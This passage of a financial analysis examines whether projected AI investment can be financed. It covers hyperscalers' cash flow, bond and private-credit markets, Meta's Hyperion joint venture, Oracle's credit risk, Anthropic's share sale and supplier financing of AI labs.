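Goldman Sachs's November forecast put AI investment in 2026 at $1.1 trillion. Under the earlier assumptions (a 10 percent return, and sellers who spend half their revenue on computing), customers would have to pay about $580 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years, or about $410 billion if it lasts eight. Current revenue of $180 billion is 31 to 44 percent of that, or 40 to 56 percent with the allowance for advertising.

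Much of the equipment bought in 2026 isn't running yet, so it is fairer to compare today's revenue with earlier spending. Companies invested about $800 billion from 2023 to 2025, which would require about $420 billion a year in revenue over five years. Today's revenue covers 43 percent of that. This share is slightly overstated, because some of the revenue already comes from chips bought in 2026.

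Chip owners have been collecting high rents even though AI customers pay modest amounts, because the labs spend far more than half their revenue on computing. Anthropic and OpenAI together are on course to spend about 90 percent of their revenue on it in 2026, and their investors cover the salaries and other costs that sales can't. This can continue for as long as investors are willing to cover the shortfall.

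Customers would have to spend about $1 trillion a year, 5.6 times what they spend now, to pay for everything bought since 2022, including the 2026 equipment. The two labs' combined revenue grew about 5.5-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so another year of that growth would nearly be enough if the other sellers grew as fast. But Goldman expects another $1.8 trillion of investment in 2027, which would raise the spending needed to almost $2 trillion a year.

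## What the largest companies can pay from their own cash

Revenue from AI customers is less than half of what the equipment already bought must earn. The hyperscalers have covered much of the gap with cash from older businesses such as advertising, online shopping and office software. They can spend this cash without a lender's approval, so it would still be available if outside investors stopped providing money. How much a scenario relies on those investors depends largely on how much of this cash is left.

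### Where the cash goes

The figures below are from earnings releases by Amazon (2026), Microsoft (2026) and Meta (2026), and from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Meta's latest quarterly figures are from *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (Xinhua, 2026). Alphabet's 2024 figures and Microsoft's for the year to June 2024 are from their annual reports.

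| Company | Twelve months | Operating cash flow, $ billion | Capital expenditure, $ billion | Free cash flow, $ billion | Capex as a share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2024 | 115.9 | 77.7 | 38.2 | 67% |
| | 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 | 92% |
| | To September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 | 125% |
| Alphabet | 2024 | 125.3 | 52.5 | 72.8 | 42% |
| | 2025 | 164.7 | 91.4 | 73.3 | 55% |
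| | To September 2026 | 179.5 | 159.8 | 19.7 | 89% |
| Microsoft | To June 2024 | 118.5 | 44.5 | 74.1 | 38% |
| | To June 2025 | 136.2 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 47% |
| | To June 2026 | 182.9 | 115.9 | 67.0 | 63% |
| Meta | 2024 | 91.3 | 39.2 | 52.1 | 43% |
| | 2025 | 115.8 | 72.2 | 43.6 | 62% |
| | To September 2026 | 133.1 | 108.0 | 25.1 | 81% |
| All four | 2024 | 451.0 | 213.9 | 237.1 | 47% |
| | 2025 | 556.2 | 356.5 | 199.7 | 64% |
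| | Latest | 663.8 | 594.4 | 69.4 | 90% |

Capital expenditure already took more than half of Amazon's operating cash flow in 2024. It passed half at Alphabet and Meta in 2025 and at Microsoft in the year to June 2026. Amazon was the first of the four to spend nearly all of its operating cash flow on capital expenditure, leaving free cash flow of $1.2 billion in the twelve months to March 2026. Alphabet's capital expenditure has exceeded its operating cash flow for two quarters in a row, and Meta's did so in the third quarter. Oracle is a much smaller company, and its capital expenditure exceeded its operating cash flow earlier, by $21.2 billion to $20.8 billion in its financial year to May 2025.

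Alphabet's operating cash flow fell 13 percent to $42.3 billion in its latest quarter, although operating income rose 30 percent. According to Rijo, the main cause was working capital, the money tied up in things like unsold stock and unpaid customer bills, which absorbed $17.4 billion. Had it not, operating cash flow would have covered the quarter's $51.4 billion of capital expenditure. Some of the $17.4 billion probably went into Google's own AI chips, which the company now sells as complete systems.

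Microsoft, unlike its rivals, still had positive free cash flow in the quarter to September, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). This is partly due to accounting, because the table leaves out what Microsoft acquired through finance leases. Its guidance of more than $140 billion for the year to June 2026 includes them, and on that basis its share would be at least 77 percent rather than 63 percent.

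Over the latest year, the four companies' capital expenditure grew about 84 percent and their operating cash flow about 26 percent. If both kept growing at those rates, their capital expenditure over twelve months would exceed their operating cash flow around January 2027.

### What a company can cut first

A company's free cash flow also has to cover payments to shareholders and some costs recorded elsewhere in its accounts, so it doesn't show how much the company has to spare. A company that runs short can stop paying shareholders, draw on its reserves or drop other investments before it borrows.

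Buybacks, in which a company purchases its own shares, are the easiest payments to stop because companies don't owe them to anyone. Meta reports spending $26.2 billion on them in 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. Alphabet bought back no shares in the third quarter. Microsoft still spent $22.3 billion on buybacks in its last financial year, so it has the most left to cut.

Dividends are harder to cut, because shareholders expect them to continue. Microsoft paid $26.4 billion in its last financial year. Meta pays about $5 billion a year, Alphabet pays roughly $10 billion, and Amazon pays none. Ending every dividend and Microsoft's buybacks would free about $64 billion a year, or 11 percent of what the four companies now spend on property and equipment.

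Cash reserves are larger but can be spent only once. Microsoft held $76.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, down from $94.6 billion a year earlier. Meta held $90.3 billion but had $83.7 billion of long-term debt. It borrowed $24.9 billion that quarter, while its free cash flow was still slightly positive, and its holdings of securities grew. Subtracting both companies' long-term debt leaves them about $43 billion together. If Alphabet and Amazon each hold around $100 billion, the four companies have less than $370 billion before subtracting debt, or about seven months of their current capital spending.

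The last possibility is to cut other investments. Meta spent $22.6 billion on stakes in private companies and on acquisitions in 2025, but only $2.1 billion in the first half of 2026. Amazon has more room to cut. Its capital spending outside the cloud division was almost $28 billion in the third quarter, and returning to the previous year's level would save around $20 billion a quarter. However, D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's $220 billion plan for 2026 includes robots, semiconductors and satellites, some of which the company may consider as important as AI.

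Other costs are nearly impossible to cut. Meta paid $18.4 billion in 2025 in taxes on its employees' share awards, which accountants don't subtract from operating cash flow. If it pays as much this year, those taxes and its dividends will use up nearly all of its $25.1 billion of free cash flow. Companies have also signed long contracts. Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031, six times its yearly operating cash flow (Rijo 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

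The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog reported in December 2025 that the big five's capital expenditure, buybacks and dividends together already exceeded their projected cash flow. In 2026, Meta and Alphabet have raised outside money even in quarters when they bought back no shares.

### The most they could spend

Without outside money, the four companies could spend at most their entire operating cash flow each year, and only if they paid no dividends and bought back no shares. Extending the latest figures to December at 26 percent annual growth gives about $715 billion for 2026. The same growth rate gives $901 billion in 2027, $1.13 trillion in 2028 and $1.8 trillion in 2030. The 15 percent case below is close to Alphabet's growth over the first nine months of 2026, and the 35 percent case is close to Microsoft's in its last financial year.

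| | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies' cash flow, growing 15% a year | $0.8 trillion | $0.9 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| Four companies' cash flow, growing 26% a year | $0.9 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| Four companies' cash flow, growing 35% a year | $1.0 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
| World AI investment in AI 2027 | $1 trillion | | |
| World AI investment in Situational Awareness | about $1 trillion | $2 trillion | $8 trillion |
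| Left for others to supply, at 26% growth | about $0.1 trillion | $0.9 trillion | $6.2 trillion |

The four companies could therefore almost cover the scenarios' $1 trillion for 2027 from their own cash. But others would have to supply nearly half of Aschenbrenner's total in 2028 and more than three-quarters in 2030. Even if the companies' cash flow grew faster, at 35 percent a year, others would still have to supply $5.6 trillion in 2030. To cover his totals by themselves, the four would need their cash flow to grow 67 percent a year to reach $2 trillion in 2028, or 83 percent a year to reach $8 trillion in 2030.

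"Others" includes companies that can use their own cash, such as the Chinese cloud providers, so outside investors would not have to supply the whole remainder. But the calculation assumes that the four companies' capital spending all goes to AI, with nothing for Amazon's warehouses, for example. If a quarter of it continues to go to other things, the four could put only about $850 billion into AI in 2028, and the remainder would rise to $1.15 trillion.

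The funding gap has also opened earlier than the scenarios imply because spending has exceeded their projections. The four companies' cash flow would cover half of the $1.8 trillion in spending that Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2027.

### Why 26 percent may not last

A sizable part of the recent growth in cash flow comes from paying less tax. American companies can deduct the full cost of much new equipment in the year they buy it, so a company that buys a lot of servers owes less tax now and more later. At Microsoft, deferred taxes reduced operating cash flow by $7.1 billion in the year to June 2025 and added $14.2 billion the year after. That $21 billion swing accounts for 45 percent of the growth in its cash flow. Meta paid $2.0 billion in income tax in the first half of 2026, on pre-tax income of $40.5 billion. The benefit reverses once equipment purchases stop growing.

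Some of the hyperscalers' cash comes from AI labs, which pay their cloud bills partly with investors' money. If investors stopped funding the labs, the hyperscalers would lose part of their cash flow just when they needed it to replace outside money.

The main argument for faster growth is that the equipment will start to earn more. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects the company's cloud sales to grow 40 percent a year in both 2027 and 2028. He also told investors that Amazon could pay for its plans, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Amazon's operating cash flow grew 29 percent in the latest year. At that pace it would reach about $230 billion in 2027, just enough to cover spending at the 2026 level of $220 billion. But the company expects to spend significantly more in 2027, so it would probably need to borrow to pay for its plans.

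Shareholders may object before the cash runs out. Amazon's shares fell 7 percent in after-hours trading when it reported third-quarter results, and D'Innocenzio attributes this partly to worry about how much cash the company is using. Alphabet's shares also fell sharply the day after it reported. Managers who share those concerns would spend much less than their business brings in.

### One cluster compared with the whole industry

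A single company could come much closer to paying for Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster, his largest, than the industry could to paying for his world total. Buying the cluster in stages would cost about $955 billion from 2028 to 2030. Microsoft would generate roughly $1.25 trillion over those three years if its cash flow grows 26 percent a year, and about $940 billion, slightly less than the cost, if it grows 15 percent a year.

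Microsoft would have to spend three-quarters of its cash flow on one cluster in the first case and all of it in the second. That would leave little or nothing for the chips that serve customers, whose payments make up part of that cash flow. A company would do this only if it were very confident in the result or if a government paid part of the cost.

Funding is much easier if a $100 billion cluster is enough for AGI, which Aschenbrenner thinks is likely. Each of the four companies generated more than $130 billion in cash in the latest year, and could pay for such a cluster over two or three years without outside money if it cut other spending. A shortage of capital would then delay the first system only a little, though it could greatly slow the spread of AI that follows in his scenario.

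### S&P's projections

S&P Global Ratings, a credit rating agency, published the most detailed public forecast in a slide report, "S&P Global Ratings' View On Artificial Intelligence And Hyperscalers", which covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) describes its main findings. The $1.3 trillion in that title must be a yearly figure, since the five hyperscalers alone will have spent almost $1.2 trillion over 2025 and 2026. In an outlook dated September 3, S&P forecast that the six companies will spend more than $7 trillion on data centers and AI from 2025 through 2030, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026).

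Subtracting the spending for 2025 to 2027 leaves about $4.5 trillion of that total for 2028 to 2030, or $1.5 trillion a year. S&P therefore expects spending to level off soon after 2027. Aschenbrenner's path requires about $14 trillion over the same three years, about three times as much.

S&P also expects all six companies to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027. It doesn't expect a recovery until 2029, while the companies themselves predict a steep rise in free cash flow in 2028. In its models, S&P generally assumes that revenue growth will speed up and capital spending growth will slow in 2028.

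Results so far support the forecast for 2026 at two of the four largest companies, Amazon and Alphabet. Amazon's free cash flow is far below zero. Alphabet's was about −$5 billion for the first nine months, and its plan requires another $63 billion to $73 billion of spending in the fourth quarter, more cash than it has ever generated in a quarter. Meta's free cash flow could end the year positive or negative. It was $11 billion after nine months, but the company's guidance implies spending $49 billion to $59 billion in the last three. Microsoft's free cash flow looks unlikely to turn negative in 2026 on the company's own definition, though it might if S&P counts finance leases as spending.

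The forecast of a recovery in 2029 fits the self-funding calculation. At 26 percent growth, the four companies' cash flow would be $1.13 trillion in 2028, $1.43 trillion in 2029 and $1.8 trillion in 2030, so it would reach the $1.5 trillion of yearly spending around the end of 2029. At 15 percent growth, it would still be below that in 2030.

Companies can't buy chips in 2027 with a surplus that arrives in 2030, though they could use it to repay a loan. At 26 percent growth, the four would generate about $6.5 trillion in cash from 2025 to 2030, not far below the $7 trillion of capital spending that S&P projects for all six companies. But in 2027 they would be about $400 billion short of S&P's $1.3 trillion, before paying any dividends. Even a build-out that levels off would therefore need several hundred billion dollars of outside money that year, about two years before S&P expects the companies'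 cash flow to recover.

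## What lenders and shareholders can supply

If S&P's forecast is right, the hyperscalers will need about $400 billion in 2027 beyond what their own businesses bring in. A lender gets back at most the loan plus interest, so it cares mainly about whether the borrower might fail. A shareholder may accept a high risk of failure for a stake in a very large success. This difference was visible in November 2026, when lenders treated Oracle as a risky borrower and shareholders bought more than $100 billion of Anthropic's stock.

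### Bonds

A company that sells bonds borrows from many investors, such as insurers, pension funds and fund managers. Rating agencies grade the borrowers. Bonds rated BBB− or better count as investment grade, and lower-rated bonds are called junk. Investors quote the cost of borrowing as a spread, the extra interest a company pays compared with the US government, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

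The five hyperscalers sold about $35 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024, $93 billion in 2025 and $132 billion in the first seven months of 2026, according to Vanguard figures published in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. Their share of new American investment-grade bonds rose from 2 percent in 2024 to 11 percent. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill 2026) gives figures for 2026 up to late November that add up to $229 billion, including $71 billion in foreign currencies. Amazon raised $99 billion of that, Alphabet $80 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each. Microsoft sold no bonds. Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market* reports estimates of $300 billion to $570 billion for all AI-related debt issued in 2026, including by chipmakers and utilities.

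Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, thinks the hyperscalers can carry this debt. They have added $365 billion of it since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization have grown by $323 billion. That measure leaves out depreciation, so it makes companies that buy a lot of chips look more profitable than they are. Meta (2026) reported that its depreciation and amortization rose 54 percent in the year to the first quarter, while its revenue rose 33 percent.

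The market as a whole looks calm. Brill puts the average investment-grade spread in the high 70s of basis points and says the extra supply has not affected other borrowers. But hyperscalers pay more to borrow than is usual for their ratings. John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, told Chief Investment Officer he had seen AA- or A-rated bonds from such companies trade like bonds rated BBB or even BB, which is junk.

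Higher spreads will hardly slow the strongest companies. An extra percentage point of interest on everything Amazon borrowed in 2026 would cost it $1 billion a year, less than 1 percent of its operating cash flow. Queen doubts that companies expecting returns of 30 to 50 percent on AI care about another 50 or 100 basis points in borrowing costs. Lenders can restrain such a company only by refusing to buy more of its bonds.

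### Bank loans, private credit and chips as collateral

Banks often lend to a project during construction and expect the owner to repay them within a few years by borrowing from someone else. This refinancing is getting harder. Brill says bond investors increasingly want finished projects, faster repayment and stronger protection in the leases, which leaves banks and private funds with more of the risk during the roughly three years it takes to build a data center.

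The law also generally bars an American national bank from lending one borrower more than 15 percent of its capital. For a bank with $300 billion of capital, about as much as the largest one has, the limit is $45 billion. That is less than half of what Amazon raised from bonds in 2026. Creating a separate borrower for each data center doesn't always get around the rule, because regulators add together loans that will be repaid from the same source.

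Private credit is lending by investment funds and insurers, which can tailor a loan to one project and usually charge more than the bond market. The International Monetary Fund estimated the global market at $2.1 trillion in 2023. In 2026 six firms, among them Apollo, BlackRock and Blackstone, announced a plan to lend $500 billion to customers of Nvidia. Nvidia said these customers had been struggling to finance chips and data centers. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments*, the firms have signed only memorandums of understanding, so the $500 billion is a target for several years, not money ready to lend. The target equals almost a quarter of the 2023 market.

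CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, showed that lenders would accept AI chips as collateral. It announced loans of $2.3 billion in August 2023, $7.5 billion in May 2024 and $2.6 billion in July 2025. A subsidiary typically borrows the money, buys the chips and holds the contract with the customer who will use them. The customer's payments repay the loan over about five years, and the lender can take the chips if the payments stop.

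The faster the chips lose value, the less they protect the lender. Suppose a lender lends $75 against $100 of chips and the borrower repays $15 of the loan each year.

| Years after the loan | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still owed | $75 | $60 | $45 | $30 | $15 |
| Value of the chips, falling 28% a year | $100 | $72 | $52 | $37 | $27 |
| Value of the chips, falling 50% a year | $100 | $50 | $25 | $13 | $6 |

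If chips lose 28 percent of their value each year, the rate that Cottier's team uses, they are always worth more than the debt. If a glut halves prices every year, the chips are worth less than the debt within a year, and the lender then depends on the customer's contract. A loan backed by a contract with Microsoft is therefore much safer than one backed by a contract with a start-up, even if the chips are identical.

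Lenders with no claim on particular chips or contracts are worried about CoreWeave. EconoTimes reported in October that the yield on one of its junk bonds had reached 15 percent. By the earlier five-year calculation, an owner who has to earn 15 percent instead of 10 must collect about 13 percent more rent each year. Rents rose by more than that in early 2026, so a neocloud could survive the higher rate if it still found lenders. It would be in far more trouble if nobody would refinance its old loans.

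### How Meta financed Hyperion

Meta moved its Hyperion campus in Louisiana into a joint venture with Blue Owl. The financing combines private credit, a special-purpose vehicle and a long lease, and Meta has published enough of the terms to show who carries the risk.

Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80 percent of the venture and Meta owns the rest. Meta (2025) announced that they would split about $27 billion of development costs in those proportions, covering buildings, power, cooling and network connections but not chips. Meta put in land and unfinished construction, Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion of cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion.

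Blue Owl raised its money through a vehicle called Beignet Investor, which sold $27.3 billion of bonds privately. Funds and accounts managed by the bond investor PIMCO bought most of the bonds, according to the buyers' law firm, Clifford Chance (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, which S&P rated A+ and which yielded 6.58 percent.

The $27.3 billion debt is larger than Blue Owl's share of the cost, about $21.6 billion, probably because it also has to cover interest until Meta starts paying rent in 2029. Interest at 6.58 percent is $1.8 billion a year, so a little over three years of interest would account for the $5.7 billion difference.

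Meta has agreed to lease the whole campus for four years, with options to extend to 20. Rent for the first four years totals $12.3 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. Even if all the rent went to the bondholders, they would still be owed about $22 billion when the first lease ended.

A residual value guarantee protects the bondholders if Meta leaves during the first 16 years. Meta promises to make up the shortfall if the campus is then worth less than an agreed sum, which starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. For example, if the agreed sum were $25 billion and the campus were worth $15 billion, Meta would pay $10 billion.

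Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet because it judges that it doesn't control the vehicle that borrowed the money. American accounting rules require a company to include such a vehicle in its own accounts if the company has a large stake in the vehicle's results and the power to direct the activities that matter most to them. Meta decided that the activity that matters most is finding new tenants or buyers for the campus, which it doesn't control. It also considers payment under the guarantee improbable, so it records no liability for that either.

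The notes to the accounts give Meta's maximum possible loss as $46 billion, far more than the campus costs to build. About $28 billion of it is the guarantee and $12.3 billion is rent. The rest is Meta's stake and the money it still has to contribute.

Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter, meaning the decision was material and especially hard to judge. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) argues that other companies can't rely on copying the deal, because a different auditor might reject the treatment. IFR also reports that the bonds rose by about 10 points when trading began, from $100 to about $110, which gave buyers a gain of roughly $2.7 billion on the $27.3 billion of bonds. Meta could have borrowed more cheaply in its own name, so it paid extra to keep the debt elsewhere.

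Hyperion therefore brought in new lenders without reducing Meta's risk by much, so it is a poor guide to what private credit would lend to a weaker company. Meta seems satisfied with the approach, since in March 2026 it approved a plan to transfer another $1.5 billion of data center assets to an outside party and develop the sites jointly.

### Exposure that the accounts leave out

Meta's leases are a larger commitment than Hyperion. At the end of March, it had signed $183 billion of leases, mostly for data centers, that had not yet begun and don't appear on its balance sheet. It had $59 billion of bonds at the time. The two sums aren't directly comparable because the leases run for as long as 30 years. If Meta paid the $183 billion evenly over 15 years, the payments would be worth about $118 billion today at a 6 percent discount rate, still twice its bonds. Meta had also made $238 billion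 of other commitments that it can't cancel, much of it for cloud computing and servers.

All of those figures are in Meta's filings. But on October 19, 2026, Mark Habib, who leads digital infrastructure at S&P Global Ratings, warned that the largest hyperscalers may have more AI-related debt exposure than public information shows, according to EconoTimes, citing Reuters. A hyperscaler may in effect guarantee somebody else's data center or back a smaller AI company's borrowing. Some of these promises may be missing both from the hyperscaler's disclosures and from the deals that S&P rates. Habib had no estimate of the total.

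Moody's had criticized the hyperscalers' disclosures in February on similar grounds. The two warnings are credible because rating agencies see more of these contracts than most investors do, but neither shows how large the hidden exposure is. S&P saw no reason to change its ratings.

Guarantees are also likely to come due at the same time. Meta would have to pay on its Hyperion guarantee if it no longer needed the campus and nobody else wanted it at a good price. That would probably happen when demand for computing was weak everywhere, so other companies' guarantees would come due too. A lender who relies on a hyperscaler's guarantee should ask how many similar ones that company has made.

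### Oracle, a weaker borrower

Oracle is building data centers as fast as much larger companies but has much less cash. At the end of August it owed $155.9 billion and held $36.4 billion, according to *Credit Markets Brand Oracle* (Scott, 2026). Its interest bill had risen 55 percent in a year, to $1.4 billion a quarter. S&P rates it BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating.

Investors can insure a bond against default with a credit default swap. On December 4, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt for five years cost $385,000 a year, a record 3.85 percent (385 basis points), according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, which cited Reuters. Dividing the yearly price by the share lenders would lose in a default gives a rough yearly chance of default. Traders usually assume a 60 percent loss, which gives 6.4 percent a year for Oracle, or more than one chance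 in four over five years. CoreWeave's price of 13.14 percent in late November implies about two chances in three over five years.

These probabilities are too high as forecasts, because sellers of insurance charge extra for taking the risk. Banks that have lent to data centers may also buy insurance to reduce their exposure, which pushes up the price. Slok disagrees that such trading explains the rise in the price of insuring hyperscalers' debt. The price of insuring banks' debt was steady in September, so he concluded that investors had become more worried about the hyperscalers themselves.

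Oracle's latest accounts look better than the price implies. In the quarter to August, capital expenditure was $28.5 billion and free cash flow was −$5.4 billion, so operations brought in $23.1 billion, more than in the whole financial year to May 2025. Oracle plans to spend $90 billion to $95 billion this financial year, which leaves $21 billion to $22 billion for each of the three remaining quarters. Operations would just cover that if they kept bringing in $23.1 billion a quarter. However, customers may have paid some of that cash in advance, and the finance chief declined to say when free cash flow would turn positive. Oracle raised another $20 billion from shares and bonds in November.

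Lenders are worried mainly about Oracle's customers. Oracle's shares fell 7.8 percent on December 4, after reports that OpenAI, one of its largest customers, had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20 percent. The yield on Oracle's bonds due in 2031 reached 8.47 percent that day. The price of insuring SpaceX's debt has also hit a record, even though the company, which now includes xAI, holds $93.5 billion in cash.

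A one-notch downgrade would make Oracle's bonds junk. Many insurers and bond funds can hold only a little junk, so some would have to sell Oracle's bonds. The American junk-bond market is worth around $1.5 trillion, and Oracle's debt equals about a tenth of that. The risk of a downgrade already gives Oracle a reason to sell shares or slow its building.

### Shares

Shareholders can't force a company into bankruptcy if growth disappoints, which makes equity better suited than debt to a lab whose revenue may arrive late. Private companies sell shares to a few large investors at a negotiated price. Anthropic raised $65 billion this way in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, so the buyers received about 7 percent of the company.

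Anthropic (2026) reported that its November stock-market listing raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares directly from Anthropic, so it received $117.6 billion before fees for about 8 percent of its shares. By comparison, all ordinary listings in the United States in 2021, then a record year, raised about $150 billion.

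Investors' enthusiasm wavered in the weeks before Anthropic's IPO. AI stocks were falling, and the company set a price range that valued it at up to $1.4 trillion, though some people had been talking of $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). But it sold shares at $83, above its range of $70 to $78, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, 2026, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*). The shares closed 17 percent higher on their first day, while American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

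The proceeds would pay for about three years of Anthropic's computing at the third quarter's rate. But the company's commitments average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, so the proceeds would cover only one of those years.

Investors expect OpenAI to list as well, and it needs the money more than Anthropic does. Its adjusted operating losses were $21 billion over the second and third quarters. At that pace, a share sale as large as Anthropic's would cover less than three years of losses. OpenAI would also be selling to many of the same investors, after reports that it missed a revenue goal.

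The lower a lab's valuation, the larger the stake it must sell to raise the same amount. Raising $100 billion means selling about 7 percent of the company at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but 20 percent at $500 billion. A fall in AI stocks would therefore make selling shares more expensive for the labs just when lenders were also becoming cautious.

### How far the money stretches

Forecasts of how much the hyperscalers must borrow are sensitive to small changes in their expected spending. Brill expects their combined free cash flow to reach a low of about −$200 billion in 2027 and to be positive again by 2029. The 2027 shortfall is half the one implied by S&P's forecast, probably because S&P expects about $200 billion more capital expenditure that year than the analyst consensus.

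If the four largest companies' cash flow grows only 15 percent a year, the $7 trillion of spending that S&P projects through 2030 would exceed that cash flow by about $1.6 trillion. In its November 2025 forecast, JPMorgan assumed that investment-grade bonds would supply a similar amount for AI, about $1.5 trillion over five years, or $300 billion a year.

The bond market could probably absorb $300 billion a year. If $132 billion was 11 percent of the new investment-grade bonds sold in seven months, annual sales are about $2.1 trillion, and $300 billion would be 15 percent of that. The strain on investors is greater than this share suggests, because most of the hyperscalers' borrowing is new. Other companies often sell bonds to replace ones coming due, so the same investors can reuse their money.

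Limits on how much investors will lend to a single company could bind sooner. Suppose buyers of American investment-grade bonds, a market of roughly $9 trillion, refused to put more than 3 percent of their money into any one company. Each hyperscaler could then owe at most $270 billion, and the five together $1.35 trillion. They already owe more than $400 billion, which leaves room for a little over $900 billion, or about two years of borrowing at $400 billion a year. The 3 percent is an illustration, since every fund sets its own limit. Such limits give hyperscalers a reason to borrow in foreign currencies and through vehicles such as Beignet, which some investors may count as separate borrowers.

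| Case | Sum that others must supply | Share of a year's new investment-grade bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' consensus, 2027 | about $0.2 trillion | 10% |
| S&P's forecast, 2027 | about $0.4 trillion | 19% |
| Goldman's forecast of world AI investment, 2027 | about $0.9 trillion | 43% |
| Aschenbrenner's path, 2028 | about $0.9 trillion | 43% |
| Aschenbrenner's path, 2030 | about $6.2 trillion | 295% |

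(The last three rows include companies that can pay from their own cash.) Bonds alone could finance the consensus and S&P's forecast. Goldman's figure for 2027 looks possible only if private credit, leases and share sales supply much of it. At their present size, all these markets together could not finance Aschenbrenner's path in 2030.

Investors could still fund an early breakthrough, since Anthropic raised more in a single week than the $100 billion Aschenbrenner thinks will probably be enough for AGI. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are the most likely to fail to raise money, as Gartner expects, followed by Oracle. Some lenders are only waiting for better terms. Brill's fund, for example, is holding back cash because it expects AI bonds to get cheaper. A company like Amazon can afford to offer better terms, but a neocloud already paying 15 percent may have to stop building.

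## Suppliers that finance their customers

Borrowers that lenders avoid can still turn to the companies that sell to them. Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in AI labs, or promised to cover some of the labs' bills, while selling them chips or computing. Supplier finance lets a customer get equipment it couldn't otherwise afford. It can also make a sale look as though the customer paid for it when the seller did.

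### One dollar in three sets of accounts

Suppose a chip maker pays $1 for new shares in an AI lab. The lab pays that dollar to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company spends it on a chip from the same chip maker. The chip costs 25 cents to make, in line with Nvidia's 75 percent gross margin, and lasts five years.

| First year | Chip maker | AI lab | Cloud company | Sum of the three |
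|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.00 | $0 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Costs | $0.25 | $1.00 | $0.20 (depreciation) | $1.45 |
| Profit | $0.75 | −$1.00 | $0.80 | $0.55 |
| Change in cash | −$0.25 | $0 | $0 | −$0.25 |

All three sets of accounts are correct. The chip maker has its dollar back and also owns $1 of shares in the lab. But if one company owned all three businesses, its accountants would cancel the sales between them and report no revenue and a loss of 5 cents, the first year's depreciation on a chip that cost 25 cents. The group has one more chip and has paid 25 cents to the chip maker's suppliers. New money arrives only when someone outside the group pays, such as a firm that subscribes to the lab's model.

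Supplier finance can increase spending by much more than the supplier puts in, because lenders can add money too. The neocloud CoreWeave has a $2.6 billion loan that covers 70 percent of the cost of its chips, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*. If a chip maker supplied the other 30 percent, each dollar it put in would support $3.33 of purchases, including $2.33 from lenders. The lenders would share the loss if the customer failed.

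In practice, less of the money comes back to the supplier, because a lab also pays salaries and a cloud company also buys buildings and other firms' chips.

### What suppliers announced and what they paid

| Deal | Announced | Paid or in force | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's investment in OpenAI | Up to $100 billion, September 2025 | $30 billion | A share purchase replaced the letter of intent |
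| Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus | $250 billion proposed | Up to $105 billion signed, nothing paid | Binding, with conditions; starts in 2028 |
| AMD's warrants for OpenAI | Up to 160 million shares, October 2025 | No cash from AMD | Binding; OpenAI earns the shares in stages |
| Amazon's investment in Anthropic | $8 billion by 2024, up to $25 billion more in April 2026 | At least $13 billion | The last $20 billion is conditional |
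| Google's new investment in Anthropic | Up to $40 billion, April 2026 | At least $10 billion | The other $30 billion depends on targets |
| Microsoft's investment in OpenAI | $13 billion in total | Nearly all | Microsoft held about 27 percent after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring |
| Nvidia's promises to buy computing from smaller clouds | $36 billion by July 2026 | $32 billion outstanding in October | Binding, with conditions |
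| Nvidia's lending platform | Over $500 billion, August 2026 | No loans by mid-November | Memorandums of understanding |

The largest announcements were the least binding. Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was a letter of intent, which states what two companies hope to agree on. Nvidia would have invested $10 billion for each gigawatt of its systems that OpenAI installed. It now estimates its potential sales at $40 billion per gigawatt for its newest systems. At that price, the plan would have returned a quarter of the price to OpenAI in exchange for shares. The plan shrank to a $30 billion stake in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

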